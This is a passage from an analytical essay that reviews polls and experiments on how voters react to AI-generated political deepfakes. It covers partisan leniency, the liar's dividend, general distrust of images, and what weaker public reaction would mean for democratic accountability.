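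The high starting point makes it harder to tell whether the norm is weakening. If AI became ordinary, objections to harmless uses might fall from 56% to 40%, and objections to deceptive uses from 67% to 51%. The gap between the two would still be 11 points, so the simplest explanation would be that people disliked AI less. But a poll that reported only the second drop would make it look as if Americans had come to tolerate deception. To track the norm against deception, pollsters need to ask about both kinds of use.

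### No loss of favour

In the second study, from 19 to 21 June 2024, 1,985 people either read about campaigns using AI to deceive, to reach voters or to run their operations, or read nothing. Those who read about deception were more worried than everyone else and more likely to see a norm violation. But they did not think elections less fair or rate the parties less favourably.

For the third study, later that month, the researchers recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Some read that Democratic candidates had used AI deceptively, some read the same about Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing. Democrats and Republicans who read about their own party reported a greater norm violation than the control group did, but they liked their party just as much. Independents and the other party's supporters didn't rate the accused party lower either.

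People who read about deception became more hostile to AI. In the second study, 38% of them supported a complete stop to its development and use, compared with 29% of the control group. They also felt less in control of their own lives. In the third study, reading about deception raised Democrats' support for a stop whichever party was to blame. A ban would burden everyone who makes or uses AI, so the threat of one gives a single campaign little reason to hold back. The campaign can still gain from the forgery, since in experiments by Hameleers and Dan, fakes did at least brief damage to the politicians they depicted.

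The studies could have missed a real penalty. Participants read a few sentences once, and Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that vivid images, repeated exposure and follow-up news coverage might have a stronger effect. The studies also measured favourability towards parties, not towards the candidates responsible. A voter who learns that some of a party's candidates used deepfakes might think much worse of those candidates, but has learned little about the rest of the party.

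The samples were also too small to reliably detect a slight loss. If the three groups of Republicans were equal in size, each had about 495 people. A comparison of two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations and will often miss a smaller one. The researchers' equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out effects above a chosen size, ruled out any substantial change. But a loss of 0.1 standard deviations could still matter in a close race. If independents' ratings of a party follow a bell curve and half of them rate it highly enough to vote for it, the party would lose the votes of about four in every hundred independents.

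### A penalty for chatbots

A later experiment did find a penalty for using AI, though it involved no deception. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the experiment, which included 1,800 Britons in February 2026 and 1,800 Americans in March. Each person named a political issue they cared about, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to talk. The researchers varied whether participants would talk to a person or an AI chatbot, and whether the campaign aimed to inform or persuade.

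Participants judged outreach by chatbot less acceptable than outreach by a person, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They also thought worse of the organisations behind it, by 0.55 and 0.48 points. One item on the acceptability scale measures the norm directly: "This kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate." The chatbot raised agreement with it by 0.37 standard deviations in the United States and 0.36 in Britain. This means that about 60% of the time, an American who had read about a chatbot would agree more strongly than one who had read about a human campaigner. An openly persuasive aim raised agreement by less, 0.21 and 0.28 standard deviations. This analysis was not planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

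These participants punished a campaign for using AI openly, while the partisans of 2024 did not punish their parties for using it to deceive. The campaign in the later experiment was unnamed and always opposed the participant's view, so nobody had any loyalty to it or a settled opinion of it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch leave open whether people would react the same way to a campaign they agreed with. American participants who felt warmer towards people with opposing opinions penalised the organisation less for using a chatbot, which suggests that hostility to the other side strengthened the reaction.

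The chatbot did not make people less willing to take part in the conversation, although willingness was low to begin with. A campaign that counted only replies would see no penalty.

### What the polls can show about change

In late October 2025, YouGov's *Most Americans react negatively when shown three AI-generated videos* reported reactions to videos that Trump had posted. In 2026, YouGov asked about AI tools in *Acceptability of AI Uses* and *AI Usage*, and about presidents' conduct in *Acceptability of Presidential Actions*. All four surveys sampled adult American citizens.

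| Dates | Question | Object | Do not object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–22 October 2025 | Approve or disapprove of Trump posting the fighter-jet video, after watching it | 70% | 19% |
| 20–22 October 2025 | The same, for a video of Barack Obama being arrested and jailed | 69% | 21% |
| 8–10 January 2026 | Should publicly available AI tools be allowed to "generate realistic images of public figures"? | 63% | 18% |
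| 2–5 February 2026 | Is it acceptable for a U.S. president to post "content about real events that has been altered by AI"? | 74% | 10% |
| 1–5 April 2026 | The January question again | 59% | 21% |

The February question comes closest to the case of the altered arrest photograph, which the White House had posted less than two weeks earlier. YouGov's poll covered 40 presidential actions, and each person rated a random 20. Posting altered content tied with banning library books and withholding disaster aid for political reasons for the most objections. Fewer people (71%) objected to a president defying the Supreme Court. Adults under 30 objected to altered content about as often as those over 65 (75% and 79%), so young adults, at least, were not much more tolerant of it. Critical coverage of the photograph may have raised the figures.

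Only the question about AI tools appears twice, less than three months apart. Objections fell by four points, but in April each person rated only ten of the fifteen uses, so about 720 people answered this question. Chance could easily produce a change that small. Objections to several uses unrelated to politics, such as giving legal advice, fell by a similar amount. The question is also about what software may do, and a person could want software restricted without minding a politician's use of it.

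YouGov's *Acceptability of President Actions* (2025) asked the public about a similar list of presidential actions in April 2025, without the item on AI. It can still show whether Americans had become more tolerant of presidential norm-breaking in general. Across the 34 actions on both lists, the share calling an action unacceptable fell by an average of 0.7 points between April 2025 and February 2026, and the share calling it acceptable fell by 1.1 points, leaving slightly more people unsure. Ten months is a short time, and many of these norms concern the courts and federal agencies, where people have other reasons for their views.

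Use of AI has grown without a matching rise in trust. In March 2026, 24% of Americans had used AI to create images, up from 16% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). The share who thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time hardly changed between the two polls, and was 21% in the later one. This is some evidence that using AI tools does not make people more relaxed about the output, but the trust question covered all AI-generated information and did not mention deception.

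Older questions provide only rough comparisons. According to Pew Research Center's *About three-quarters of Americans favor steps to restrict altered videos and images*, support for restrictions was already high before AI image generators came into public use. Its figure of about three-quarters is close to the 74% who objected to a president's altered posts in 2026, but people can favour restrictions on everyone and still excuse a particular politician. Polls about worry are even harder to compare. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024) found in May 2024 that 39% of Americans expected AI to hurt the election process and 37% were not sure. A Marist poll in March 2026, cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), found that 85% expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. These questions measure different things,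 since someone could expect plenty of misinformation but little harm from it.

These polls show that disapproval was widespread in 2025 and 2026, but the questions differ too much to establish whether it has risen or fallen since 2023.

Wording also affects how many people appear to object to deception itself. In a poll by FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, two-thirds of respondents thought it unacceptable to use AI to make a realistic ad showing a candidate at an event they never attended, but only 39% objected to a campaign using software to hide a candidate's wrinkles. That gap of about 28 points is much larger than the 11 points between deceptive and other uses in the 2024 survey. People seem to distinguish sharply between kinds of falsification when a question describes them concretely.

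### Saying and doing

Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a poll of 1,000 people conducted from 13 to 18 May, found that 44.7% said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI for websites, ads and canvassing scripts. About half of that group said "much less likely".

A voter can give that answer without changing her vote, as when a Democrat who would never support a Republican says she would be even less likely to. The question also names no party and covers harmless uses, so it partly measures the general dislike of AI that appeared in the 2024 survey. The party experiment is better evidence of how people react to a real party, because it compared ratings from people who had and had not learned of the deception instead of asking them to predict their own behaviour.

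A voter can sincerely disapprove of a deception without changing her vote. Suppose she rates her party's candidate at 70 out of 100 and his opponent at 30, then takes ten points off her candidate's rating when she learns that he used a deepfake. She still prefers him by 60 to 30. Only voters who had preferred him by less than ten points would switch, and a polarised country has few of them. This does not explain the 2024 result, however, because the example assumes that ratings fall, and the parties' ratings did not measurably fall.

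One explanation for the missing penalty is that voters had already counted dishonesty against the politician. Someone who assumes that politicians deceive people learns little from another example. In YouGov's *Trump's job approval, immigration and assimilation, vaccines, and more* (2026), 52% of Americans said in August that Trump often lies, and 20% said he sometimes does. A new forgery by his press office is unlikely to change many of those opinions. The penalty would then be missing even if the public cared about honesty as much as ever.

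### Leniency towards one's own side

Partisan leniency means judging the same conduct less harshly when one's own side does it. Dolan (2024), in *Republican voters show leniency toward moral misconduct by party members, study finds*, describes an experiment by the political scientists David Redlawsk and Annemarie Walter. In the last month of the 2020 presidential campaign, 2,997 Americans each read about an invented politician who did something wrong, such as mocking a constituent with mental health problems, giving jobs to supporters or ignoring safety rules during a disaster. The politician was a Democrat or a Republican, or had no stated party. Participants then said whether they agreed with responses ranging from an apology to removal from office.

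Among people who thought a wrong was minor, Republicans wanted more punishment than Democrats did, but much less if the politician was a Republican. Among those who thought it moderate or severe, Democrats wanted more punishment than Republicans did, and as much for their own side as for the other. Republicans also rated the wrongs as less severe overall. Redlawsk suggested that Republicans may care about moral violations as much as Democrats do but not see these ones as severe.

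None of the invented politicians lied, so the study does not show how partisans treat deception. It also took place during a bitter election in which, as Dolan notes, the incumbent was known for frequent moral transgressions. Voters might have judged differently in a calmer year, or with a president of the other party in office.

The YouGov polls show that objections depend heavily on whom people have in mind. In January 2026, 67% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats objected to allowing AI tools to make realistic images of public figures. In February, when the question was about a president's posts and the president was a Republican, 57% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats objected. The questions differ in other ways, but if partisanship explains the change, it raised objections among Democrats by more than it lowered them among Republicans.

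Republicans were even more forgiving when YouGov showed them Trump's own videos. They were split on the fighter jet video (42% approved and 43% disapproved), and more approved of the Obama video than disapproved (48% to 38%). The videos are plainly artificial, and the Republicans who liked the jet video may have just found it funny, which was the word they chose most often to describe it. Finding such a video funny does not conflict with the majority's view that a president should not alter records of real events.

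A Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos survey reported in Axios' *Poll* (2026) found that 79% of Republicans, and 80% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024, reacted negatively to his posting an image of himself as Jesus. The offence was religious, and a negative reaction does not mean a lost vote, but loyalty did not stop these supporters from criticising him. If nearly all Republicans had approved of the altered arrest photograph, loyalty alone would therefore be a poor explanation.

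People may not notice their own leniency. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults, 71% said that explaining how information was gathered was extremely or very important in making it factual, while only 21% said the same of whether they agreed with it. Yet in Calvillo and Smelter's experiment on political headlines, party loyalty affected accuracy ratings about five times as much as repetition did.

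### The liar as a truth-teller

Some voters may reward a candidate for lying. In *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue* (2018), the sociologists Oliver Hahl, Minjae Kim and Ezra Zuckerman Sivan ask how voters can find a candidate authentic while knowing that he lies. They concentrate on common-knowledge lies, which the audience can easily recognise as false. Nobody could expect such a lie to fool people, so telling one openly breaks the rules. Voters who think the political system is illegitimate may then see the liar as willing to defy the people who run it. On this account, he is telling a deeper truth about the system, even though his statement is false.

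In two online experiments built around an invented college election, participants who belonged to a group with reason to think the system unfair were more likely to see a lying candidate as authentic. Supporting the same side without that grievance did not produce the effect, so it differs from partisan leniency. A survey of voters after the 2016 presidential election found the same pattern.

The theory would fit the altered arrest photograph only after the alteration became public, because until then viewers who believed the tears were real had no defiance to admire. Once reporters had exposed the edit, Kaelan Dorr's promise that the memes would continue made it an open breach of the norm. The Independent's *Trump's use of AI images sparks alarm and misinformation fears* reports that the deputy press secretary, Abigail Jackson, also shared a post mocking the criticism. Zach Henry, the consultant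 who defended the picture as a meme, thought a fierce reaction was an advantage because it helps a post go viral. If he is right, criticism can benefit the person it condemns by spreading the image and by showing supporters that people they oppose are angry.

This kind of appeal works only if other people still hold the norm. If the public stopped minding forged pictures altogether, a press office would show no defiance or courage by posting one, and aggrieved voters would have no reason to admire it. Applause for an admitted forgery is therefore weak evidence that the norm has gone, and may even be a sign that the poster's opponents still hold it.

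Lenient partisans should like their own politician about as much after a forgery as before, while those who admire defiance should like him more. In the 2024 party experiment, supporters' ratings did not change significantly, which fits leniency better. But the researchers did not separate participants who thought the system illegitimate from the rest, and a text describing campaign deception lacks the open contempt for the rules that the defiance explanation requires.

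### An eroded norm or one that never bound parties

The missing penalty could mean that voters have stopped punishing deception or that they never punished it much. The date of the party experiment, June 2024, helps to decide which. Few Americans could have seen many AI-made campaign ads by then, since campaigns spent less than $50,000 on them that year. The penalty was already missing, so growing used to such images cannot have removed it.

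The pattern also predates the technology. In experiments during the 2016 campaign, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that fact-checks of Trump's false claims made people's beliefs, including his supporters', more accurate but did not change how favourably they viewed him. In 2020, the Republicans in Redlawsk and Walter's experiment were already more lenient towards their own side over minor wrongs, though the Democrats were not. Redlawsk told Dolan that violations which would once have sunk any candidate seemed to have no discernible effect on Trump's support. He is describing an erosion of the norm, but this is his impression of political history, and the experiment had no earlier round to compare with.

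Voters do punish some breaches. Jungherr and colleagues cite research in which candidates lost support for excessive negativity or incivility. Viewers can see rudeness in the ad itself, but they usually learn of a deception from someone else, often a reporter or an opponent whom the candidate's supporters distrust. Voters may therefore have punished deception less than rudeness long before anyone could fake a video.

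A norm can restrain parties even if breaking it loses them no votes. Reporters, donors, colleagues and election lawyers can all make trouble for a campaign, and the studies of 2024 did not measure their reactions. Campaigns may also have overestimated how likely voters were to punish them. If so, the fear of a backlash that held some of them back from using generative AI was partly mistaken, and each unpunished forgery would have weakened that fear.

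Researchers could test whether the norm is eroding by repeating the 2024 party experiment after each election and asking participants to rate candidates as well as parties. They would also need a group who read about a forgery made without AI, such as a cropped photograph with a false caption. If voters punished that forgery but excused the deepfake, the leniency would be specific to AI. If they excused both in election after election, public disapproval had probably never hurt parties much.

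## Whether the result is general distrust instead of tolerance

A voter who doesn't object to a forged photograph may have come to tolerate forgery or may have stopped trusting photographs. Nate Persily told Walker that the main harm from AI-made media will not be people falling for fakes. He worries more that bad actors will dismiss something real as a deepfake. On this account, people who keep seeing fakes come to doubt everything they see, including genuine images, even if they condemn deception as firmly as before.

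### Where the two accounts disagree

| After seeing many fakes | Habituation to deception | General distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a genuine photograph | No change | Falls |
| Belief in a new fake | No change | Falls |
| Anger at a forgery that reporters have proved | Falls | No change |
| Wish to punish the proven forger | Falls | No change, if the proof convinces |
| Wish to punish a politician whom a genuine recording shows taking a bribe | No change | Falls |

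Distrust is a shift in the criterion c, so people reject more genuine pictures as well as more fakes. They can become more distrustful without becoming less angry about deception. Someone furious that the White House altered the arrest photograph might distrust every official picture afterwards because of it.

Distrust can still weaken punishment, because people become unsure what happened. Suppose a voter thinks a forger deserves a penalty of 80 out of 100 but is only half convinced that the picture is forged. If she reduces the penalty in proportion to her doubt, she will ask for 40. A habituated voter who is certain of the forgery but minds it half as much as he used to will also ask for 40. A pollster who records only the penalty cannot tell whether distrust or tolerance lowered it. In most of their experiments, Effron and Raj told participants that the headlines were false, so doubt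 about the facts is unlikely to explain the leniency they found there.

### Uncertainty after a deepfake

Vaccari and Chadwick, in *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, describe a spiral in which uncertainty about fabricated posts leads to distrust and then cynicism, and people take less care over what they share. Their evidence is an experiment published in 2020, in which 2,005 British adults watched one of three versions of a well-known fake. In it, the comedian Jordan Peele impersonated Barack Obama, with AI animating Obama's face, and had him call Donald Trump a "dipshit". Two versions, lasting four and 26 seconds, stopped at the insult. The full video went on to reveal Peele.

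After people watched one of three versions of a fake video in which Obama insulted Trump, the researchers asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that. Similar shares of each group said yes (between 14.9% and 16.9%). But 35.1% of those who saw the four-second version and 36.9% of those who saw the 26-second one answered "don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the version revealing that the video was fake. Every group watched a video, so the reveal may have settled doubts that people already had, rather than the deceptive versions creating new ones.

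The effect on trust was tiny. People who answered "don't know" trusted news on social media 0.175 points less on a four-point scale. The deceptive versions of the clip made that answer 8.5 percentage points more likely, so they lowered trust through uncertainty by about 0.015 points (0.085 × 0.175), or one two-hundredth of the scale's length. One clip could hardly do more. The effects of repeated exposure might add up, but the experiment did not test repetition.

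The fake also dates from 2018, and its content was so unlikely that half the participants rejected it. A plausible deepfake made with the tools of 2026 would probably deceive more people and leave fewer uncertain. The uncertainty Vaccari and Chadwick measured may therefore partly be a reaction to fakes that were not fully convincing.

### Warnings that spoil real videos

People learn about deepfakes from news reports and official warnings as well as from the fakes themselves. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested whether such warnings make people doubt real videos. In the first of two preregistered experiments in 2020, 1,396 Americans watched an invented politician, played by an actor, promise to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw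 a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a warning above the clip that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. The warning did not identify this clip as fake.

Participants then rated their agreement that the video was a deepfake, from −3 to +3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.50 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 for the real recording. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, but the warning did not help participants tell the two versions apart. Among those who saw the deepfake, 35.4% called it a deepfake with the warning, compared with 24.2% without it.

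The second experiment used a genuine clip of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising in a 2002 debate to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants all knew his party, so the clip could reasonably have surprised them. The warning raised the share who called it a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also lowered the share who said Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points, so it led some participants to reject a true fact they had watched him state a few minutes earlier.

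Participants may have taken a warning placed directly above a clip as a hint that the clip was a deepfake, a sensible inference that would not carry over to the evening news. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that in ordinary life much more time may pass between hearing a warning and seeing a video. They also point out that political deepfakes were uncommon when they ran the experiments, and that repeated exposure to deepfakes might shrink the effect. An American who has heard the warning many times by 2026 may learn nothing from hearing it again, or may already doubt most videos without it. The quality of the fakes matters less here than in the British experiment, because the worrying result concerns real recordings.

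Other ways of informing people seem to work better. In a study that one of its researchers described in the Conway Daily Sun, written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. Telling people that fakes exist gives them a reason to doubt every video, but teaching them what to look for may limit their doubt to certain videos.

### Finding out that one was fooled

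In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou studied people who discover that a deepfake has fooled them. They gave 951 Germans a real or deepfaked recording, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video, and measured their reactions before and after telling them whether it was real. Exposure to a deepfake made people find media of every type less credible, and learning that the recording was fake did not undo this. Participants also became less confident that they could tell real from fake, even if their recording was real.

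That loss of confidence is not necessarily harmful. Hashmi's participants overrated their own accuracy by 12 or 13 percentage points, so less confidence would have made their self-assessments more accurate. The fall in credibility is harder to justify, since it affected media that had deceived nobody. Of these results, it best fits general distrust, but it shows only how people felt shortly after a single unpleasant surprise.

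### Fakes and belief in real pictures

Hashmi's and Grinfeld's experiments give little support to the idea that seeing fakes makes people doubt real pictures. Hashmi's participants doubted real videos no more often after learning that half of what they had watched was fake, and Grinfeld's came to trust repeated genuine photographs more, even though AI-generated images were mixed in with them. Neither experiment tested months of exposure or compared people who had seen many fakes with people who had seen none.

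In *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, Farooq and de Vreese (2025) showed 292 British adults a mix of AI-generated and other images for ten seconds each. The images were of the sort that people spread as disinformation. Participants were more likely to accept AI-generated images as authentic if they looked realistic, but they were less sure of those answers. They seem to have judged by appearance while suspecting that appearance was a poor guide. People who distrusted images in general would have rejected the realistic ones too.

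People may have been wary before AI images spread. Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay pooled studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries and found that people are good at telling true news from false, but lean towards doubting true news. If scepticism was already common, widespread doubt in a 2026 survey would not show that the images caused it.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a wrongdoer gains by calling genuine evidence fake. Other people can also make this accusation, and sincerely. When Gabon's ailing president appeared in a video, many people suspected a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video among their reasons. Forensic analysts never found any manipulation, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes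 themselves*.

In August 2024 Trump claimed that Kamala Harris, his opponent, had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her arrival at a rally. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own pictures. Atlantic Council (2024) describes a supposed proof that spread online, that the side of Harris's plane did not reflect the crowd. There was no reflection because the plane was angled away from the crowd. The accusation was unusually easy to refute because there were so many witnesses. A similar claim about a recording of a private conversation would be harder to refute, since few people would have heard the conversation.

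Politicians who lie about genuine recordings benefit from other people's forgeries, which make their denials more credible even if they lie no more convincingly. Suppose that 100 damaging recordings of politicians are circulating and two are fake. Every politician shown in a fake denies it. Half of those shown in genuine recordings also deny them, and the other half apologise. That makes 49 false denials and two true ones, so a voter who hears a denial should still think the recording 96% likely to be genuine. If 30 of the 100 are fake, there are 35 false denials and 30 true ones, and the figure drops to 54%.

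Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured the benefit in five preregistered experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. They used real scandals in which four politicians, two from each party, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Participants read the remarks or watched them on video. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake, while others read no statement. One version of the statement stressed that nobody can know what is true any more ("uncertainty" in the table), and another blamed political opponents ("blame"). The researchers then asked whether participants would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

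| Denial | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |
| Blame | +0.15 | +0.21 | No reliable gain | +0.14 |

Both denials were effective against written reports. In February 2021, 44% of those who read about a scandal and no denial said they would not support the politician, and a denial cut that to 32–34%. Across the experiments, blaming opponents raised support most among the politician's own party (by 0.28 standard deviations compared with saying nothing), but it also raised support among the other side (by 0.17), so partisan loyalty cannot be the whole explanation.

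Politicians' denials mostly failed against video, except just after the 2022 elections. Partisan feeling may have been stronger then, and awareness of deepfakes had grown. Only 8% of that sample had never heard of them, compared with 22% in February 2021. Either change might explain the exception, but the two samples came from different survey companies, so neither explanation is secure. The comparison between text and video is also slightly uneven, because a politician can call a written story false without accusing anyone, but calling a video a deepfake accuses someone of making it.

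These results all predate convincing video generators that anyone can use. If denials failed against video because people thought video was hard to fake, they should work better now. Nobody has shown that they do, but the older results aren't good evidence that video still protects the public from liars.

Two other findings limit what the experiments can show about general distrust. Denials did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, but trust was already so low (between 23% and 33%) that it had little room to fall. In the third experiment, with 2,996 people, a claim of misinformation raised support more than an apology did (by 0.10), but not reliably more than a plain denial that never mentioned fake news. Much of the benefit may therefore come from denial itself, with deepfakes adding little.

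The effect of denials on belief in the scandal was also unclear. People believed the story less after a denial than after an apology, but an apology admits that the story is true. Schiff and colleagues found no reliable difference in belief between denial and silence until their last experiment, when they asked specifically whether the politician had really said the words. Among people who saw no denial, 44% believed the politician had, compared with 36% of those who saw the uncertainty version and 35% of those who saw the blame version. Voters can apparently warm to a politician who denies a story without becoming much surer that it is false.

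### Loyalty and detection in Sudan

In Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023, people have had strong reasons to accept or reject recordings regardless of their quality. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined the most-liked comments under two posts on X, one that presented a deepfake as genuine and one that presented a genuine recording as a deepfake.

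In March 2024 the news presenter Jonny Gould posted audio in which the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that AI had generated it. Of 106 comments, 82.1% rejected the post and 9.4% accepted it. But only 10.3% of the sceptical commenters' reasons concerned AI. Another 37% expressed distrust of Gould, and 16.4% came from people who seemed to accept the recording but objected to his interpretation, for example by arguing that the army needed the buildings. Many of these people would probably have rejected a genuine recording as well, so the high rejection rate doesn't show that they were good at detecting AI.

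In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol did the opposite, calling an embarrassing leaked conversation AI-generated, though investigators found that it was authentic. Of 105 comments, 91.4% rejected his claim and 1.9% accepted it. The most common reason, at 35.2%, was that AI could not have made the recording, with its overlapping voices. Another 16.4% of the reasons concerned his reputation. Commenters were certainly using political judgement, but many were also listening closely. They did not distrust everything, since most believed the recording and doubted the denial.

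In the third case, the public wanted a denial to be true. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread the story that Hemedti, the leader of the Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that AI had produced the videos of him alive. Beam Reports later surveyed people about the story. Of the 378 respondents who had seen a video of him after the reports of his death, 52.6% believed it was real, and the rest doubted it or were unsure. Mohamed calls this a "perceived deepfake", where the audience itself claims that the video is fake.

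Comments are weak evidence of what people believe. Commenters are probably more partisan than people who scroll past, and the most-liked comments are likely to be those the poster's critics or followers favor. Mohamed also counted a comment as distrustful if it rejected either the recording or the story around it. Still, the conclusion that loyalty mattered more than detection in the Burhan and Hemedti cases agrees with a more controlled experiment. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that 5,724 Americans in 2020 were more likely to doubt a scandal if it hurt their own party, whatever the evidence.

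Selective doubt of this kind has different political effects from general distrust. If everyone doubted everything equally, a genuine recording would lose force against all politicians, but when people doubt only what hurts their side, it loses force mainly among the politician's own supporters, whose disapproval the politician fears most.

### "Don't Panic (Yet)"

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argue that fears about AI and elections are exaggerated because mass persuasion is hard with any tool. In one experiment they cite, 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. They argue that misinformation also depends on demand, since people look for claims that suit them. A false caption or an old photograph is usually enough, so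 a better fake meets no new need. In their view, politicians who are willing to lie matter more than the software.

The counts from 2024 support them. Researchers who analysed two million WhatsApp messages in India found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 that went viral. Others found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election. Meta said that AI accounted for less than 1% of the fact-checked misinformation on its platforms around that year's elections. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann et al., 2025) also cites research suggesting that most visual disinformation needs no advanced technology, though that research dates from 2021 and 2023.

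The essay's argument that campaigns seldom use the technology no longer holds in the United States after the surge in AI-made ads in 2026. It holds better in Canada, where few people saw synthetic images during the 2025 election. The essay's claim about persuasion has held up so far, since the American ads did not obviously change votes.

The altered arrest photograph supports the sceptics' view that the willingness to deceive comes first, because the White House chose to publish it. But it also poses a problem for *Don't Panic (Yet)*, which relies on reputation to keep powerful sources honest. The essay's example is a news organisation, for which exposure as an AI forger would usually be fatal. A government doesn't lose its audience so easily, and people consult its pictures because it is the government. The essay also observes that people judge a picture by its source more than by its realism,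 which is a concern here because the source itself had altered the picture.

Willingness and technology are largely compatible explanations. A press office that would never have paid a retoucher for an afternoon's work may make the same change in a minute with AI tools. These tools can also give people an excuse to call a recording fake, though Simon and Altay think AI gives liars a marginal advantage at most. They argue that partisans will accept a convenient denial with or without evidence, which fits the Hemedti case well. The Schiff experiments fit this argument less well, since denials also won over some of the politicians' opponents.

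Simon and Altay suggest that people may become choosier about sources instead of doubting everything. They note that after earlier scares, such as the spread of Photoshop, society developed new norms and tools for catching manipulation and largely kept its trust in pictures. They concede that the evidence rules out only strong, measurable effects on elections, and that subtler ones are harder to detect. A slow loss of trust in photographs or a slow rise in tolerance of forgery would be one of these subtler effects, and neither would show up in vote totals.

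Doubt also has an advantage, because repetition does not make claims seem truer when people distrust the source or think the information around them is poor. Repeating Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less. That seems to conflict with Grinfeld's finding that repetition worked better on people who gave images low ratings. Both results could hold if a cautious temperament offers little protection but a specific reason to distrust a source offers a lot.

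### Caution or resignation

Learned caution and resignation can produce the same answer to a survey. A cautious viewer waits for better evidence and accepts it when she gets it, while a resigned viewer has concluded that checking is pointless, though she may still mind being deceived. Sarah Kreps told Walker that constant vigilance becomes "tiring because it's just more of an inconvenience", and that people may end up assuming content is fake until someone proves otherwise. So caution can turn into resignation if checking takes too much effort.

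The Levy Armstrong case shows how a researcher could distinguish a cautious viewer from a resigned one. If they saw only the tearful photograph, both might say they could not tell whether it was real. The researcher would then show them her husband's seven-minute video and the version of the photograph that Homeland Security posted. The cautious viewer would conclude that the tears were false and the video genuine, while the resigned viewer would say that anyone could have faked all three.

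A larger test could measure this with d'. Suppose that at first both kinds of viewer call 90% of fakes and 60% of real pictures fake, which gives a d' of 1.03. The researchers then let them check instantly who else has published each picture and whether other footage agrees with it. If cautious viewers then call 95% of fakes and 10% of real pictures fake, their d' rises to 2.93. Resigned viewers would ignore the information, so their d' would stay near 1.03. Making viewers wait a few seconds for each check would show how much effort they will put in before they give up.

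Researchers would also have to ask viewers whether a proven forgery makes them angry and whether they want the forger punished. Cautious and resigned viewers should both want punishment, though resigned viewers might complain only if they thought it would work. If a viewer still didn't object when the forgery was proven and complaining seemed likely to work, habituation would be the better explanation.

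Some evidence suggests that information can still reduce doubt. In the British experiment, fewer people were unsure after Peele revealed himself, and in a further experiment Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check could eliminate the gain from a false denial. Those participants received the correction from researchers, so the results do not show whether people who see fakes every day would look for one themselves.

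## What weaker public reaction would mean for democratic oversight

Even when a cautious viewer works out that a government picture is false, the government faces no consequences until people complain, reporters or opposing politicians press the complaint, and somebody with power acts on it. The harm from weaker reactions therefore depends on which of these people stop doing their part and whether anyone else can do it for them.

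### From a forgery to a penalty

| Step | What has to happen | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A viewer, a reporter or the person depicted establishes that the picture is false | Worse detection, belief strengthened by repetition, or a sense that checking is pointless |
| Objecting | People say publicly that it was wrong | Less anger, or a belief that nobody else minds |
| Taking it up | News organisations and opposing politicians press the matter | Editors and politicians who expect little interest |
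| Imposing a cost | Voters, courts, officials or employers punish those responsible | Leniency towards familiar wrongs or towards one's own side, or doubt about the proof |

In the moral repetition experiments, repetition lowered condemnation by a few points. That drop could make people less likely to object to a deceptive image or penalize those responsible, but it would not stop a picture editor from noticing a forgery. General distrust harms both detection and response, because distrustful people stop checking images and then do not believe proof of a forgery.

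Slightly weaker reactions at each step between a forgery's release and the loss of votes could add up, because the probabilities multiply. As an invented example, suppose that people notice 80% of a campaign's forgeries, half of those draw public objections, the press covers half of the ones that do, and one in ten of those covered loses the campaign 100,000 votes. Each forgery then has a 2% chance of losing those votes, for an expected loss of 2,000. If each step became a tenth less likely, the expected loss would fall to about 1,300. A campaign that hoped to gain 1,500 votes from a forgery would have reason to hold back before the change but not after it, though few campaigns calculate so neatly.

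Weaker public reaction to deceptive AI-made images would probably change little in elections, because voters seem to punish their own party for deception rarely, if at all. It would do more harm to penalties that still work, such as a reporter's hostile questions or a donor's embarrassment.

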